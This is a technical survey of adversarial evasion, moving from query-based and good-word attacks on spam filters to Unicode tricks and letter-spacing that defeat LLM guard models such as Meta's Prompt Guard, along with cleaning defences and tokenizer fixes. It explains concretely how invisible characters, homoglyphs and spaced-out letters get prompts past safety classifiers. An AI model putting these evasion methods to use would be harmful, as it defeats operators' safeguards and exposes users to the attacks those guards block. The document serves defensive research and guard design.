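When features can take any numerical value, the spammer can find a message whose cost is as close to the minimum as desired. The spammer first finds a message almost exactly at the threshold, then shifts one feature by a set amount, which puts the message at a known distance from the threshold. From there, the spammer changes each other feature separately until the verdict changes, and the size of that change gives the feature's weight relative to the first. The lowest-cost message changes only the feature with the largest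 weight relative to its cost, because changing any other feature would cost more for the same reduction in the filter's score.

This doesn't work for words, which are either present or absent, so one change may not be enough. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. Yet if all changes count equally, the spammer can find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning all the weights.

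A small example explains the factor of two. A message is 12 points over the threshold, and the cheapest version that passes has four changes, so at least one of them removes 3 points or more. The spammer has a version with nine changes and can't undo any of them without the filter flagging it. Any eight of the nine must then remove less than 12 points, an average of under 1.5 each, so the weakest two of those eight remove less than 3 between them. Replacing these two with the one strong change gives a version that still passes, with only eight changes. An improvement of this kind exists whenever a version has more than twice as many changes as the cheapest. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two versions have in common.)

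Lowd and Meek tested this method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum entropy filter, which has the same form but learns its weights by logistic regression. Each word added or obfuscated counted as one change. Choosing from a dictionary of 23,000 words, the spammer needed a median of 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. More than half the results were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none was more than 50% above it, so the method did much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

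The median number of queries was about 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. With a list of 1,000 common words, it fell to 25,000 and 10,000, but the number of changes rose to 34 and 12. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the spammer found no word that changed the verdict. The filter also flagged 10% of good mail, which Lowd and Meek attribute partly to volunteers labelling their mail inconsistently.

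### Measuring good-word attacks

A spammer who sends millions of messages wants a list of words that works for most of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek used the same Hotmail data to measure how many innocent words it takes to get half of the blocked spam past a filter.

| Source of the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words (four word lists) | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
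| Words frequent in English but rare in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| The first good words found by queries | 59 | 20 |
| The best words found by queries | 29 | 9 |

The words in the third row took 3,000 to 4,300 queries to find, and those in the last row took 62,000 to 69,000. Whether the better list is worth the extra queries depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Finding the words in the second row takes no queries, only public collections of English and of spam.

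Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because many spammers were already doing this and a filter trained on recent spam had learned to associate such words with spam. In Wittel and Wu's test, by contrast, adding 400 random words had gotten most versions past SpamBayes.

Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes, but a spammer who could query it needed far fewer good words to defeat it. It had given some innocent words very large negative weights, which helped on ordinary mail but gave the spammer more to exploit. Training it to keep its weights smaller increased the number of words an attack needed by 60% to 100%, though it remained more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to which filter will better resist attack.

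Lowd and Meek considered adding random errors to the filter's answers, but a spammer can repeat each query and average the errors out, while ordinary users would still be affected by them. They found only frequent retraining effective. Adding words found by querying the filters initially cut the amount of blocked spam by between 62.5% and 99.9%. After they retrained the filters on 5,000 messages in which the spam contained such words, the same attack on another 5,000 messages cut the amount of blocked spam by at most 0.15%.

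The recovery is impressive, but the spammer in the second test was still using the old word lists. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers find new words. Dalvi and colleagues had simulated such a contest over many rounds with a spammer who could only add words, and it never stabilized. The spammer added the most innocent words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer dropped them. Once the words looked innocent again, the spammer went back to using them. The defender's payoff alternated between two values.

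### Equilibria and uncertain defenders

Both papers assume values for what a spammer loses by changing a message, rather than measuring them. Lowd and Meek assign the same loss to adding a word as to obfuscating one, although adding twenty neutral words at the end of an advertisement probably loses fewer customers than disguising twenty words in the middle. A defender who gets these values wrong will prepare for the wrong change. The 2004 game also assumes that the spammer plans only for the ordinary filter and ignores how the defender might respond.

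Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, object that each player in the game of Dalvi and colleagues adapts only once. They look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by being the only one to change. Dalvi and colleagues had proved that one exists in the special case where each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but went no further because the number of possible filters grows doubly exponentially with the number of features.

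Dritsoula and colleagues make the problem manageable by giving the attacker a reward that depends on the attack, minus a fixed penalty if the defender detects it. The defender gains whatever the attacker loses, minus a penalty for false alarms. They find that the defender has to choose at random among several filters, each of which flags everything worth more than a certain amount to the attacker.

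An example with two messages shows why. Suppose a blatant advertisement is worth 5 to the spammer, a mild one is worth 3, and detection reduces either value by 4. The defender always flags the blatant one, which leaves the spammer with 1. If the defender never flagged the mild one, the spammer would send it and keep all 3. If the defender always flagged it, the spammer would go back to the blatant one, and flagging mild messages would catch only legitimate mail that resembles them. Flagging the mild one half the time reduces its average value to 3 − 2 = 1, so the spammer has no reason to prefer either. In equilibrium the spammer also randomises, roughly copying how often normal users send each kind of message but using only the kinds with the highest payoff.

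This explains why each fixed reply in the 2004 simulation kept leading to another. The approach is harder to use in practice, because the defender has to know what every attack is worth to the attacker. Not every equilibrium model calls for randomising. Dritsoula and colleagues cite work by Brückner and others that finds a single, non-random equilibrium under certain conditions, when the defender may only set the weights of a fixed kind of classifier. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019) computes an equilibrium for linear classifiers by letting each side respond to the other in turn, but it assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, which the presence or absence of words does not.

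Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in their own *Adversarial classification*, keep the single round of the 2004 game but do not assume that the defender knows the spammer's costs and beliefs. The defender instead describes them with probability distributions. A program draws many possible spammers from these distributions, works out what each would do, and calculates the share that would turn an original *x* into the received message *x*′. The filter then adds up the possible originals as before, but multiplies each one by its share. If the defender knew the spammer's costs and beliefs, every share would be 0 or 1.

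In the earlier example, suppose the defender thinks the spammer has an 80% chance of altering the first advertisement into the received text, and a 50% chance for the second. The number of spams per million is then 1 + 0.8 × 12 + 0.5 × 7 = 14.1. This is only 4.7 times the number of good messages, so the filter passes the text that it flagged when the defender was certain. The uncertainty also helps with the lazy spammer, because the probability of undisguised spam is no longer exactly zero, though Naveiro and colleagues say that undisguised spam still had very low weight in their experiment.

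The Bayesian filter was tested on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, against a spammer who could add at most one word. Its accuracy under attack stayed above 90% when the defender's guesses about the spammer were right on average, and above 87% in every setting where the spammer's beliefs differed from those guesses. The game-theoretic filter did about equally well against a spammer who behaved as expected, but fell behind as the spammer's behaviour departed from expectations. Too much uncertainty about the spammer also made the Bayesian filter worse, so the defender still needs to know something about the spammer.

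The method also takes a lot of computation. If the spammer may add or remove any of *n* words, there are 2ⁿ possible alterations, and the program has to simulate many spammers for each original it considers. Naveiro and colleagues reduce the work by sampling the originals and limiting how many words the spammer can add. This limit is easier to justify for 54 words than for the vocabulary of a real mail system.

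### Filters in which added words cannot help

A defender can also make good-word attacks impossible without predicting anything about the spammer. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a filter whose score is

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it isn't, every weight *w* is zero or positive, and *b* is negative. An empty message therefore counts as good mail, and adding words can never lower the score. In training, words typical of good mail end up with a weight of zero, so they don't affect a message's score, though they still influence the value of *b*.

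Fleshman and colleagues compared the non-negative filter with an ordinary one on the TREC spam collections of 2006 and 2007, against a spammer who knew all the weights. Adding seven words to each message got all the 2006 spam past the ordinary filter, and four words were enough for the 2007 spam. Spam flagged by the non-negative filter could not get past it, no matter how many words the spammer added.

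Without an attack, this filter was considerably less accurate than the ordinary one. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 mail and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 mail. The share of spam missed rose from 0.7% to 18.0% in 2006 and from 0.1% to 6.0% in 2007. Of the messages flagged in 2006, 8.8% were good mail, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary filter. One would expect this from a filter that can't count anything in a message's favour. If a friend writes about winning a free ticket in a lottery, the filter can't use the rest of the letter to offset those words.

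The trade-off between robustness and accuracy was better for malware detection. MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes, missed 95.4% of malicious files after an attacker appended suitable bytes to them. Restricting the network to non-negative weights reduced this to 0.6%, but also lowered its accuracy without an attack from 94.1% to 89.4%.

In theory the 0.6% should have been zero. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special padding symbol, and because malicious files in the training data tended to be shorter, the network had learned to treat padding as slight evidence of malware. Appending bytes displaced some of the padding, so the attacker removed features the network used as evidence even though they had only added to the file. Random bytes worked just as well as carefully chosen ones.

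Fleshman and colleagues present the method as a defence against additions only. In the worked example, it makes the innocent word useless, so the spammer disguises A and B, at a cost of 3.0 instead of 2.8. Fleshman and colleagues argue that forcing spammers to alter the message itself is valuable because it takes them more effort. This is surely right for a spammer who relies on padding, but the method does nothing against disguised words, because a filter that doesn't recognise "lottery" adds no points for it.

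They also suggest using the ordinary filter on normal days and switching to the non-negative one during an attack. This would avoid most of the loss of accuracy if the defender notices the attack in time.

### From word filters to guard models

The same trade-off applies to guard models. An attacker will prefer the change that gets past the guard with the least risk that the language model misreads the disguised text. The tests by Zheng and colleagues suggest that this risk varies a lot from model to model, so a defender can't use one set of risk estimates for every model that a guard might protect.

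Guards can also reveal information through their verdicts. If a chatbot visibly blocks some prompts, each attempt gives the user a yes-or-no answer, although the user may not know whether the guard or the language model refused. An operator can limit the number of attempts or suspend an account that sends thousands of similar prompts. Neither measure works if the guard's weights are public, because anyone can then run it privately as often as they like. Access to the weights brings the attacker close to the full knowledge that Lowd and Meek thought unrealistic for spam.

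Their theorems about linear filters don't carry over to neural guards, because they assume each feature has a fixed weight. In a neural guard, the effect of a word depends on the words around it. For example, "kill" is harmless in "how do I kill a Python process", so a good guard has to let "process" reduce the suspicion. This helps ordinary users, but it also lets attackers imitate harmless contexts. There may still be easy ways past the guard, but the proof that a spammer can always get within a factor of two no longer applies.

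Non-negative weights would be hard to transfer for the same reason. They work in MalConv because it keeps only the strongest response to each pattern anywhere in the file, so extra bytes cannot weaken an existing response. Most guards are transformers, which represent each token partly based on the other tokens. An added sentence can therefore change how the network represents a harmful one, even if every weight in the final layer is positive. A guard that ignored all reassuring context would also have to flag the question about Python.

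The assumption of fixed features is the most problematic one for disguised text. Lowd and Meek call it an idealisation to assume that the spammer knows the features and can set them at will. The assumption is reasonable enough when the features are whole words. Adding "meeting" to an email changes only one feature, so the change has a definite penalty and a definite effect.

A subword tokenizer breaks this connection, because a single space inside a word can change several features at once. Adding characters can also remove a token, as when someone types "f r e e" and the token "free" disappears. A filter with non-negative token weights couldn't be evaded by adding words, but those three spaces could still defeat it.

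If each character were a feature instead, the list of features would be the same for every spelling. But the score would then depend on how the characters combine into words, and would no longer be a sum of separate weights. The defender can also change the features, by switching tokenizers or removing the gaps between letters before classification. The 2004 game does not allow this. Dalvi and colleagues thought adversarial filters would always need human intervention, and proposed a version of the game in which people could add new features in every round.

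## Invisible and lookalike Unicode characters

A spammer can also change the tokens a filter receives without changing anything a reader sees. Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode, the standard most of them use, gives each character a number called a code point. The Latin letter *o* is U+006F and the Cyrillic letter *о* is U+043E. Most fonts draw the two identically, but a program treats them as different characters.

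Some Unicode characters are invisible. A zero-width space marks a place where a line may break, and the zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring letters connect. Others set the direction of writing, for example when an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) sort the ways of misusing Unicode into four categories.

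| Category | A reader sees | A program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | free | "fr" and "ee" with a zero-width space between them |
| Lookalike letters (homoglyphs) | lottery | "lottery" with a Cyrillic *о* |
| Direction controls | account 1234 | "account 4321" and characters that reverse the digits on screen |
| Deletion controls | prize | "prxize" with a backspace after the *x* |

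Deletion controls are the hardest to use in practice. Most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker usually has to send the stored characters straight to the classifier.

### Unknown tokens and split words

A tokenizer's vocabulary may contain "lottery", but it is unlikely to contain the same word with a Cyrillic *о*. Many older models replace anything missing from the vocabulary with a single unknown token, so they can't distinguish a disguised "lottery" from a rare surname. Graham's filter handled this better because it kept a separate record for each new spelling and could learn that "l0ttery" meant spam. Even when a model's vocabulary contains the odd spelling, it probably appeared only a few times in the training data, so the model has learned little about it.

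An invisible character inside a word may become an unknown token and may also split the word, so that the model receives "fr", an unknown token and "ee" instead of "free". An invisible character between two words only adds the unknown token, though this can still affect how a model interprets the words on either side.

Many current language models avoid unknown tokens by breaking an unfamiliar character into bytes. In UTF-8, the most common Unicode encoding, the Cyrillic *о* takes two bytes and a zero-width space takes three. This preserves the character, so a model with enough training may still recognize the word. But the tokens differ from the usual ones for "lottery", and a small guard may have seen few of them in training. The attacker benefits most when the guard discards the strange letter and the language model behind it keeps it.

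### The 2021 experiments

Scammers were already using lookalike characters in July 2000, when a web address spelled "paypal" with a capital *I* in place of the final *l*. In 2018, the developers of SpamAssassin discussed zero-width characters in extortion emails. Boucher and colleagues tested how much harm these existing tricks could do to neural models. They used five open-source models and three commercial ones, covering translation, toxic comment detection, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names and classifying emotions. A program searched for the most damaging places to make one to five changes in each text. It could query a model without limit but could not inspect it.

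For toxic comments, the main test used IBM's open-source Toxic Content Classifier and 250 toxic sentences from Wikipedia discussions. Lookalike letters, direction controls and deletions each reduced the classifier's performance, by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the classifier's training data had included them or, more likely, that its tokenizer ignored them. The models for recognizing names and emotions were also immune to invisible characters, but the translation model was not. So the change a reader is least likely to notice isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Google's Perspective, a commercial service for detecting toxic comments, was also vulnerable in a test on 50 sentences.

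The program could read the IBM classifier's probabilities, which many services hide, but hiding them would probably not have helped much. In the test of whether one sentence follows from another, the attacker tried to force each of the three labels. About a third of these attempts succeed with no changes, because one of the three labels is the right one. With five changes, up to 80.0% succeeded when the attacker could read the probabilities and up to 79.6% when it could read only the label. Lowd and Meek's proof about yes-or-no answers covers only linear filters, but here too the labels were nearly as useful as the probabilities.

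These results come from using repeated queries to fit the changes to each sentence, and adding characters at random would presumably work less well. Still, altered text can sometimes affect a system it wasn't fitted to. In a small test of 20 sentences, texts that Boucher and colleagues had altered to mislead Google's translation service also worsened Microsoft's translations, and vice versa.

### Reading the text from a picture

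Invisible and lookalike characters alter a program's input but look normal to a reader, so Boucher and colleagues proposed giving the program the text as it appears on screen. Their defence renders the text as an image, reads it with optical character recognition (OCR) and passes the result to the original model, which doesn't need retraining.

They tried this on the English-to-French translation model, with the 500 sentences they had altered in each of the four ways. The defence stopped every attack that used invisible characters, direction controls or deletions, and most of those that used lookalike letters. It also lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misreads ordinary letters. OCR misreads lookalikes more often, so the defence weakened as the number of lookalikes grew. They did not test it on toxic comments, and drawing and reading an image for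 every message would considerably slow a guard whose main advantage is speed.

A picture of the displayed text is the right thing to check when the recipient is a person, but a language model receives the stored characters, including those a person can't see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) reports that language models can follow instructions written in invisible characters, particularly when they have access to tools. If the guard reads the picture and the model reads the original text, such an instruction reaches the model but not the guard. The operator can avoid this by giving both the same cleaned text.

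### Guards since 2021

The measurements in *Bad Characters* are now mainly of historical interest because it tested none of today's guard models, but its general warning has held up. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors of prompt attacks on prompts with altered characters. Five of the detectors were tested on prompt injections, which try to make a language model follow instructions its operator did not give. The average share of these labelled harmless ranged from about 20% to 88%, depending on the detector.

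Those figures count the labels that detectors gave the altered prompts, not how often the prompts still worked on a language model. Hackett and colleagues checked the latter but say it needs more rigorous study. The figures may also include prompts that a detector had missed before anyone altered them, so they are not strictly evasion rates. One of the five detectors missed more than 60% of the original prompts. The wide spread still suggests that the weakness depends heavily on how developers build and train a particular detector.

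Developers can change the tokenizer, as Meta later did for its own guard model, or look for text with unusual token statistics. The simplest fix is to clean the text before tokenizing it.

### Cleaning in three steps

Suppose someone writes "free lottery" with a full-width *f* (a wide form used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters), a zero-width space inside "free" and a Cyrillic *о* in "lottery". Each cleanup step reverses one of these three changes.

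| Stage | "free" | "lottery" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | full-width *f*, zero-width space | Cyrillic *о* |
| After compatibility normalisation | ordinary *f*, zero-width space | Cyrillic *о* |
| After removing invisible characters | free | Cyrillic *о* |
| After mapping lookalike letters | free | lottery |

**Compatibility normalisation.** The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonically equivalent sequences should always look the same. For example, *ç* can be written as one character or as *c* followed by a separate cedilla. Compatibility equivalents represent the same underlying character but may look different, like the full-width and ordinary *f*. NFKC normalisation breaks characters down using both kinds of equivalence, puts any accents in a fixed order and then recombines letters with accents where a single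 character exists.

NFKC doesn't convert the Cyrillic *о* to the Latin *o*, because Unicode treats them as different letters even though they look the same. It doesn't remove zero-width spaces either. It can also change the meaning of harmless text, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that developers must not apply it blindly to arbitrary text.

A program can remove invisible characters by deleting every character on a list. The detector of AI-generated text in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) removes all characters that Unicode classes as format characters, including zero-width and directional marks. Backspaces belong to a different class, so a developer who uses this list needs a separate rule for them.

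Direction controls need more care. If the program only deletes them from the example in the first table, it is left with "account 4321", while the reader still sees 1234. To recover the displayed order, it has to apply Unicode's rules for mixed-direction text, as Boucher and colleagues recommend, before deleting the controls. Deleting invisible characters also doesn't help with ordinary spaces between letters, which are visible and which normal text needs.

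**Mapping lookalike letters.** Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), supplies a table that assigns each character a prototype of one or more characters. The prototype of the Cyrillic *с* is the Latin *c*, and the prototype of *œ* is *o* followed by *e*. To compare two strings, a program puts each string's characters into display order, separates letters from their accents, drops invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its prototype, and separates the accents again. The result is called the string's skeleton, and two strings with the same skeleton are confusable.

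Comparing skeletons works well for stopping someone from registering a user name or web address that looks like another person's, which is its main purpose. Skeletons are much less suitable for cleaning a message. In a skeleton, the digit 1 becomes its prototype, a small *l*, so "11 dollars" becomes "ll dollars". That does no harm when both strings are converted the same way, but a classifier has learned from text with normal digits. The Unicode Consortium compares skeletons to hash codes and says they are not intended for display.

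The table also disagrees with NFKC on 31 of its about 6,565 mappings, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, a post by the blogger paultendo. For example, NFKC turns the long *s* of old printing into an ordinary *s*, while the table turns it into *f* because it looks like one.

### How well cleaning works

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) measured the three steps on nine detectors of AI-written text. These are not safety classifiers, but they use the same kinds of tokenizer. Removing zero-width characters restored 97% of the documents exactly and returned all nine detectors to their normal performance. One detector, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human-written documents, flagged 98% of them when zero-width characters were present and 1% after they were removed. Users can paste in invisible characters without knowing it, so removing them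 may reduce false positives as well as false negatives.

One study compared the full Unicode table of lookalike letters with a short table of 47 pairs. The full table replaced 98.0% of the substituted characters, and the short one only 61.8%. Yet detection recovered to between 86% and 104% of its normal level with the short table and did not recover with the full one. The full table also increased false positives on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors, while the short one increased them for none. The full table probably did worse because it also rewrites many ordinary characters, so even clean text no longer resembles the detectors' usual input.

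The short table is clearly the better choice on this evidence, but the test used a fixed set of substitutions. An attacker who knew the 47 pairs could use other lookalikes. Cleaning also did not help with documents in which synonyms had replaced about a fifth of the words, as expected, because synonyms use ordinary letters.

There is some evidence that cleaning text also helps safety classifiers. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, cleaned text before it reached their Polish safety classifier. On adversarial text, this cut the number of changed predictions by two thirds and recovered 6.9 percentage points of F1, averaged over the classifier's five categories. They also included lookalike letters and misspellings in the training data.

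*DeBERTa-ConPara* found that cleaning the training data as well was a mistake, because it removed disguised examples the detector could have learned from. The final version trains on raw text and cleans only the text it classifies.

### Text that needs these characters

If an English-language service deleted every zero-width character, few users would notice any change except in emoji. Many emoji are several smaller ones held together by zero-width joiners, and without the joiners they would split into their parts. In other languages, deleting zero-width characters damages ordinary words.

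Some languages need invisible characters to spell words correctly. The Unicode Consortium gives a Persian example in which the same letters mean "names of" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. In Malayalam, the word for "eyewitness" is misspelled if the non-joiner is missing. The name "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a zero-width joiner, and without it the first part takes a form that readers would find unacceptable. If cleaning removed these characters, a classifier trained on ordinary Persian would receive an unfamiliar spelling of an ordinary word, so cleaning can cause the error it was meant to prevent.

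Thai and Khmer normally have no visible spaces between words. Writers and publishing software can insert zero-width spaces to mark the boundaries, mostly so that lines don't break mid-word. Deleting these spaces leaves the visible letters unchanged but removes the marked boundaries, so the tokenizer may split the text in different places.

Mapping lookalikes can also damage legitimate text. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, consists entirely of letters with Latin lookalikes, and the full table turns it into "cop". A program can reduce the damage by mapping only words that mix alphabets, such as "lottery" with one Cyrillic letter. This spares most Russian text, but it misses English words written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes, such as the Unicode Consortium's example, "scope". Flagging every word that could be a lookalike in another alphabet would also flag a great many legitimate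 Latin and Cyrillic words.

Removing accents also works better in English than in other languages. *DeBERTa-ConPara* includes this step, but in Polish it would turn "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard).

The Unicode Consortium has more precise rules for the joiners, written for names and identifiers. A non-joiner may appear between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, or at certain places in the letter clusters of Indian scripts. A joiner is allowed only in such clusters. A guard could use these rules and delete both characters everywhere else. It would then remove a non-joiner from the middle of "lottery", since Latin letters don't connect, and keep the one in the Persian word. The rules still allow some invisible differences. In Tamil, for instance, most of the permitted sequences look the same with or without the joiner. The rules also don't cover the zero-width spaces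 used in Thai and Khmer, so a developer would need separate rules for those.

Another option is to keep both the raw and the cleaned text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the two, raising an alert if cleaning removed control or format characters, and recording what it removed. It also recommends testing that the guard's tokenizer and the language model's handle Unicode the same way. In English, a zero-width character inside a word is rare enough to justify a closer look. But the same alert would go off constantly on Persian text unless the operator adjusted it for the language or ignored joiners where the spelling requires them.

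## Meta's Prompt Guard and spaced-out text

Ordinary spaces are harder to clean up than invisible characters. In 2024, putting spaces between letters defeated Meta's Prompt Guard almost completely. Meta's fix a year later included a tokenizer that deletes every space.

Meta released Prompt Guard in July 2024 with its Llama 3.1 language models. According to Meta's documentation, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the model is small enough to check every input before a language model receives it. Meta made it by fine-tuning mDeBERTa-v3-base, a multilingual model from Microsoft, or training it further on labelled examples. These included web text, ordinary prompts, known attacks, and attacks that Meta had generated or had collected while testing earlier versions. The main network has 86 million parameters. Another 192 million store an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary.

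Prompt Guard gives each text one of three labels.

| Label | What it covers | Where Meta advised using it |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Explicit attempts to override a model's instructions or safety training | Users' messages and outside content |
| Injection | Commands that seem out of place, or instructions directed at a language model | Outside content, such as web pages |
| Benign | Everything else | |

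Users normally give a chatbot instructions, so Meta advised developers to ignore the injection label when checking users' messages. A web page has little reason to instruct a language model, so either an injection or a jailbreak label is grounds for blocking its text.

In Meta's own tests, Prompt Guard detected 99.9% of jailbreaks from the same sources as its training data and flagged 0.4% of harmless texts. On English data from a different source, it detected 97.5% and flagged 3.9%. It detected only 71.4% of instructions hidden in documents. Meta warned that attackers could use the model's public weights to design inputs that evade it. Meta still thought the model worth using because less motivated attackers mostly rely on well-known phrases, and an attack has to get past both the guard and the language model.

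### The audit of July 2024

Robust Intelligence's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024), published within a week of Prompt Guard's release, tested the model on 450 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests for checking whether language models refuse. Prompt Guard flagged all 450 in their original form. When the auditors rewrote them, mainly by spacing out the letters, it flagged only one, an evasion rate of 99.8%.

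The spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments needed thousands of queries to find good words for a particular filter, but spacing out the text worked against Prompt Guard on almost every prompt and didn't have to be adapted to each one.

Robust Intelligence also says that language models understand spaced-out prompts, but it gives no success rate. A model could understand a spaced-out request and still refuse it, because a harmful request on its own does nothing to override the model's safety training.

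### What the 100% baseline means

The baseline result is somewhat odd for the same reason. Prompt Guard flagged every one of these requests, even though it is meant to detect attempts to take control of a language model, and simply asking for help with a crime is not such an attempt.

The injection label probably explains this. Robust Intelligence counted a prompt as detected if the guard labelled it either an injection or a jailbreak. According to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, the 450 prompts included 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks. These are presumably the guard's own labels, since SORRY-Bench sorts its requests by the kind of harm. If so, an operator who followed Meta's advice for users' messages would have blocked only the 17 jailbreaks, or 3.8% of the prompts, even with normal spacing.

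Meta describes the combined score for the two labels as the probability that a text contains "any embedded instructions (malicious or benign)". A request for a pancake recipe is also an instruction to a language model, so the guard might have flagged 450 harmless requests just as reliably. The audit includes no false positive rate that would rule this out.

The audit shows that spacing out the letters stopped the guard from recognising instructions. The guard may never have been able to recognise harmful requests, so the audit doesn't show that it lost that ability. The failure is still serious, because recognising instructions in outside content is a large part of the guard's job. But if an operator used the guard only to check users' messages, the drop from 100% to 0.2% overstates how much protection they lost.

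### Were unchanged letters the cause?

The auditors found the weakness by comparing Prompt Guard's embeddings with those of the original mDeBERTa. For each token, they calculated the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the changes to the numbers in its embedding. For example, if fine-tuning changed an embedding from (0.20, −0.50, 0.10, 0.40) to (0.21, −0.50, 0.08, 0.41), the changes would be 0.01, 0, 0.02 and 0.01 in size, and the mean absolute error would be 0.01.

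Robust Intelligence found large changes for words such as "poem", "passage" and "news", but very small ones for single English letters. It concluded that fine-tuning had barely changed the letters, and that this was why a prompt broken into letters escaped detection.

This is a correlation, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is the cause. Most embeddings hardly changed, with an average change below 0.0003 across all the tokens the two models share. Many of the ordinary words in the 450 prompts probably kept nearly their original embeddings too, yet the guard still flagged those prompts.

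Embeddings are only the network's input. Fine-tuning can also change the main network's 86 million parameters, which determine how it combines the tokens. A network could therefore learn to recognise a sequence of letters even if the letters' embeddings stayed the same.

A lack of spaced-out text in the training data would explain both observations more simply. An embedding changes mainly when its token appears in training examples. If few examples contained single-letter tokens, those tokens' embeddings would barely change, and the main network would get little training in recognising attacks written with them. The gap in training data would then cause both the unchanged embeddings and the failure the auditors observed.

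One could test this by fine-tuning the model again on examples that include spaced-out attacks and spaced-out harmless text, while keeping the embeddings fixed. If the model then detected new spaced-out attacks, the embeddings could not have been the obstacle. The audit includes no such experiment. But comparing embeddings led the auditors to a real weakness, so it may be a useful way to choose what to test. Their advice to include more diverse attacks in development and testing is sensible under either explanation.

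### The first repair

Meta acknowledged the problem and fixed it, according to a later version of the audit from Cisco, which now owns Robust Intelligence. One way to fix it is to clean the text before the guard receives it. DragonHPC's documentation for a software library that can run the guard, *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, describes a "hotfix" that removes spaces where they break up larger tokens. In the earlier example, this should turn "f r e e" back into "free".

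Such a repair sits outside the model, so a developer who downloads the model and runs it with different software doesn't get the cleaning step and may not know that one is necessary. Putting the step into the tokenizer avoids this problem, because the tokenizer comes with the model.

### Prompt Guard 2

Meta released a second version of Prompt Guard in April 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, a set of security tools for AI agents. The new version comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* describes several changes, including more training data, a narrower task, a new loss function and a modified tokenizer.

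The new version has only two labels, benign and malicious. A text counts as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the injection label because it found the label too broad to be useful. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the old approach caused too many false positives because the guard had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for.

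The second version's narrower task leaves some attacks to other defences. One of Meta's examples for the first version was a search result or similar outside text containing an instruction for the language model to send the user to a certain website to reset a password. The second version is not meant to catch this, because the text contains no explicit attempt to override anything. For such cases, Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend adding AlignmentCheck, an experimental tool that uses a larger language model to check whether an agent's actions still serve the user's goal.

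Repeating the 2024 test would also be a poor way to check the repair, because under the new definition most plain harmful requests should count as benign with or without spaces. A proper test would be to take jailbreaks that the new guard detects, space them out, and count how many it then misses.

The second change, to the loss function, was meant to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. A loss function is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Meta added a penalty based on the network's "energy", an idea it took from a 2020 paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs. If the network's raw scores for the two labels are *a* and *b*, the standard definition of the energy is

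*E* = −log(e^*a* + e^*b*)

A harmless training text might get a raw score of 8 for benign and 1 for malicious. The probability of benign depends only on the difference between the scores, and a difference of 7 gives 0.999. Scores of 3 and −4 give the same probability and therefore the same cross-entropy, but their energy is about −3 instead of −8. Meta penalises large negative energies on benign prompts, so training pushes the model towards the more moderate scores of 3 and −4.

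According to Meta, the penalty discourages the model from overfitting to the benign examples in its training data. Without it, a network can keep raising its scores for features found only in those examples. Harmless text from another source lacks these features, so it can look suspicious just because it is unfamiliar. The penalty presumably makes the network rely more on signs of an actual attack.

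### A tokenizer that deletes spaces

The third change deletes spaces, which rejoins spaced-out letters. *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) gives a harmless example in which "hi there this is a test" becomes "hitherethisisatest". The tokenizer also applies NFKC normalisation and then deletes spaces again, probably because NFKC turns some unusual kinds of space into ordinary ones. It chooses new boundaries only after this, using the Unigram method, which picks the division with the most probable pieces.

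| Typed text | Text after the spaces are gone |
|---|---|
| free lottery | freelottery |
| f r e e l o t t e r y | freelottery |
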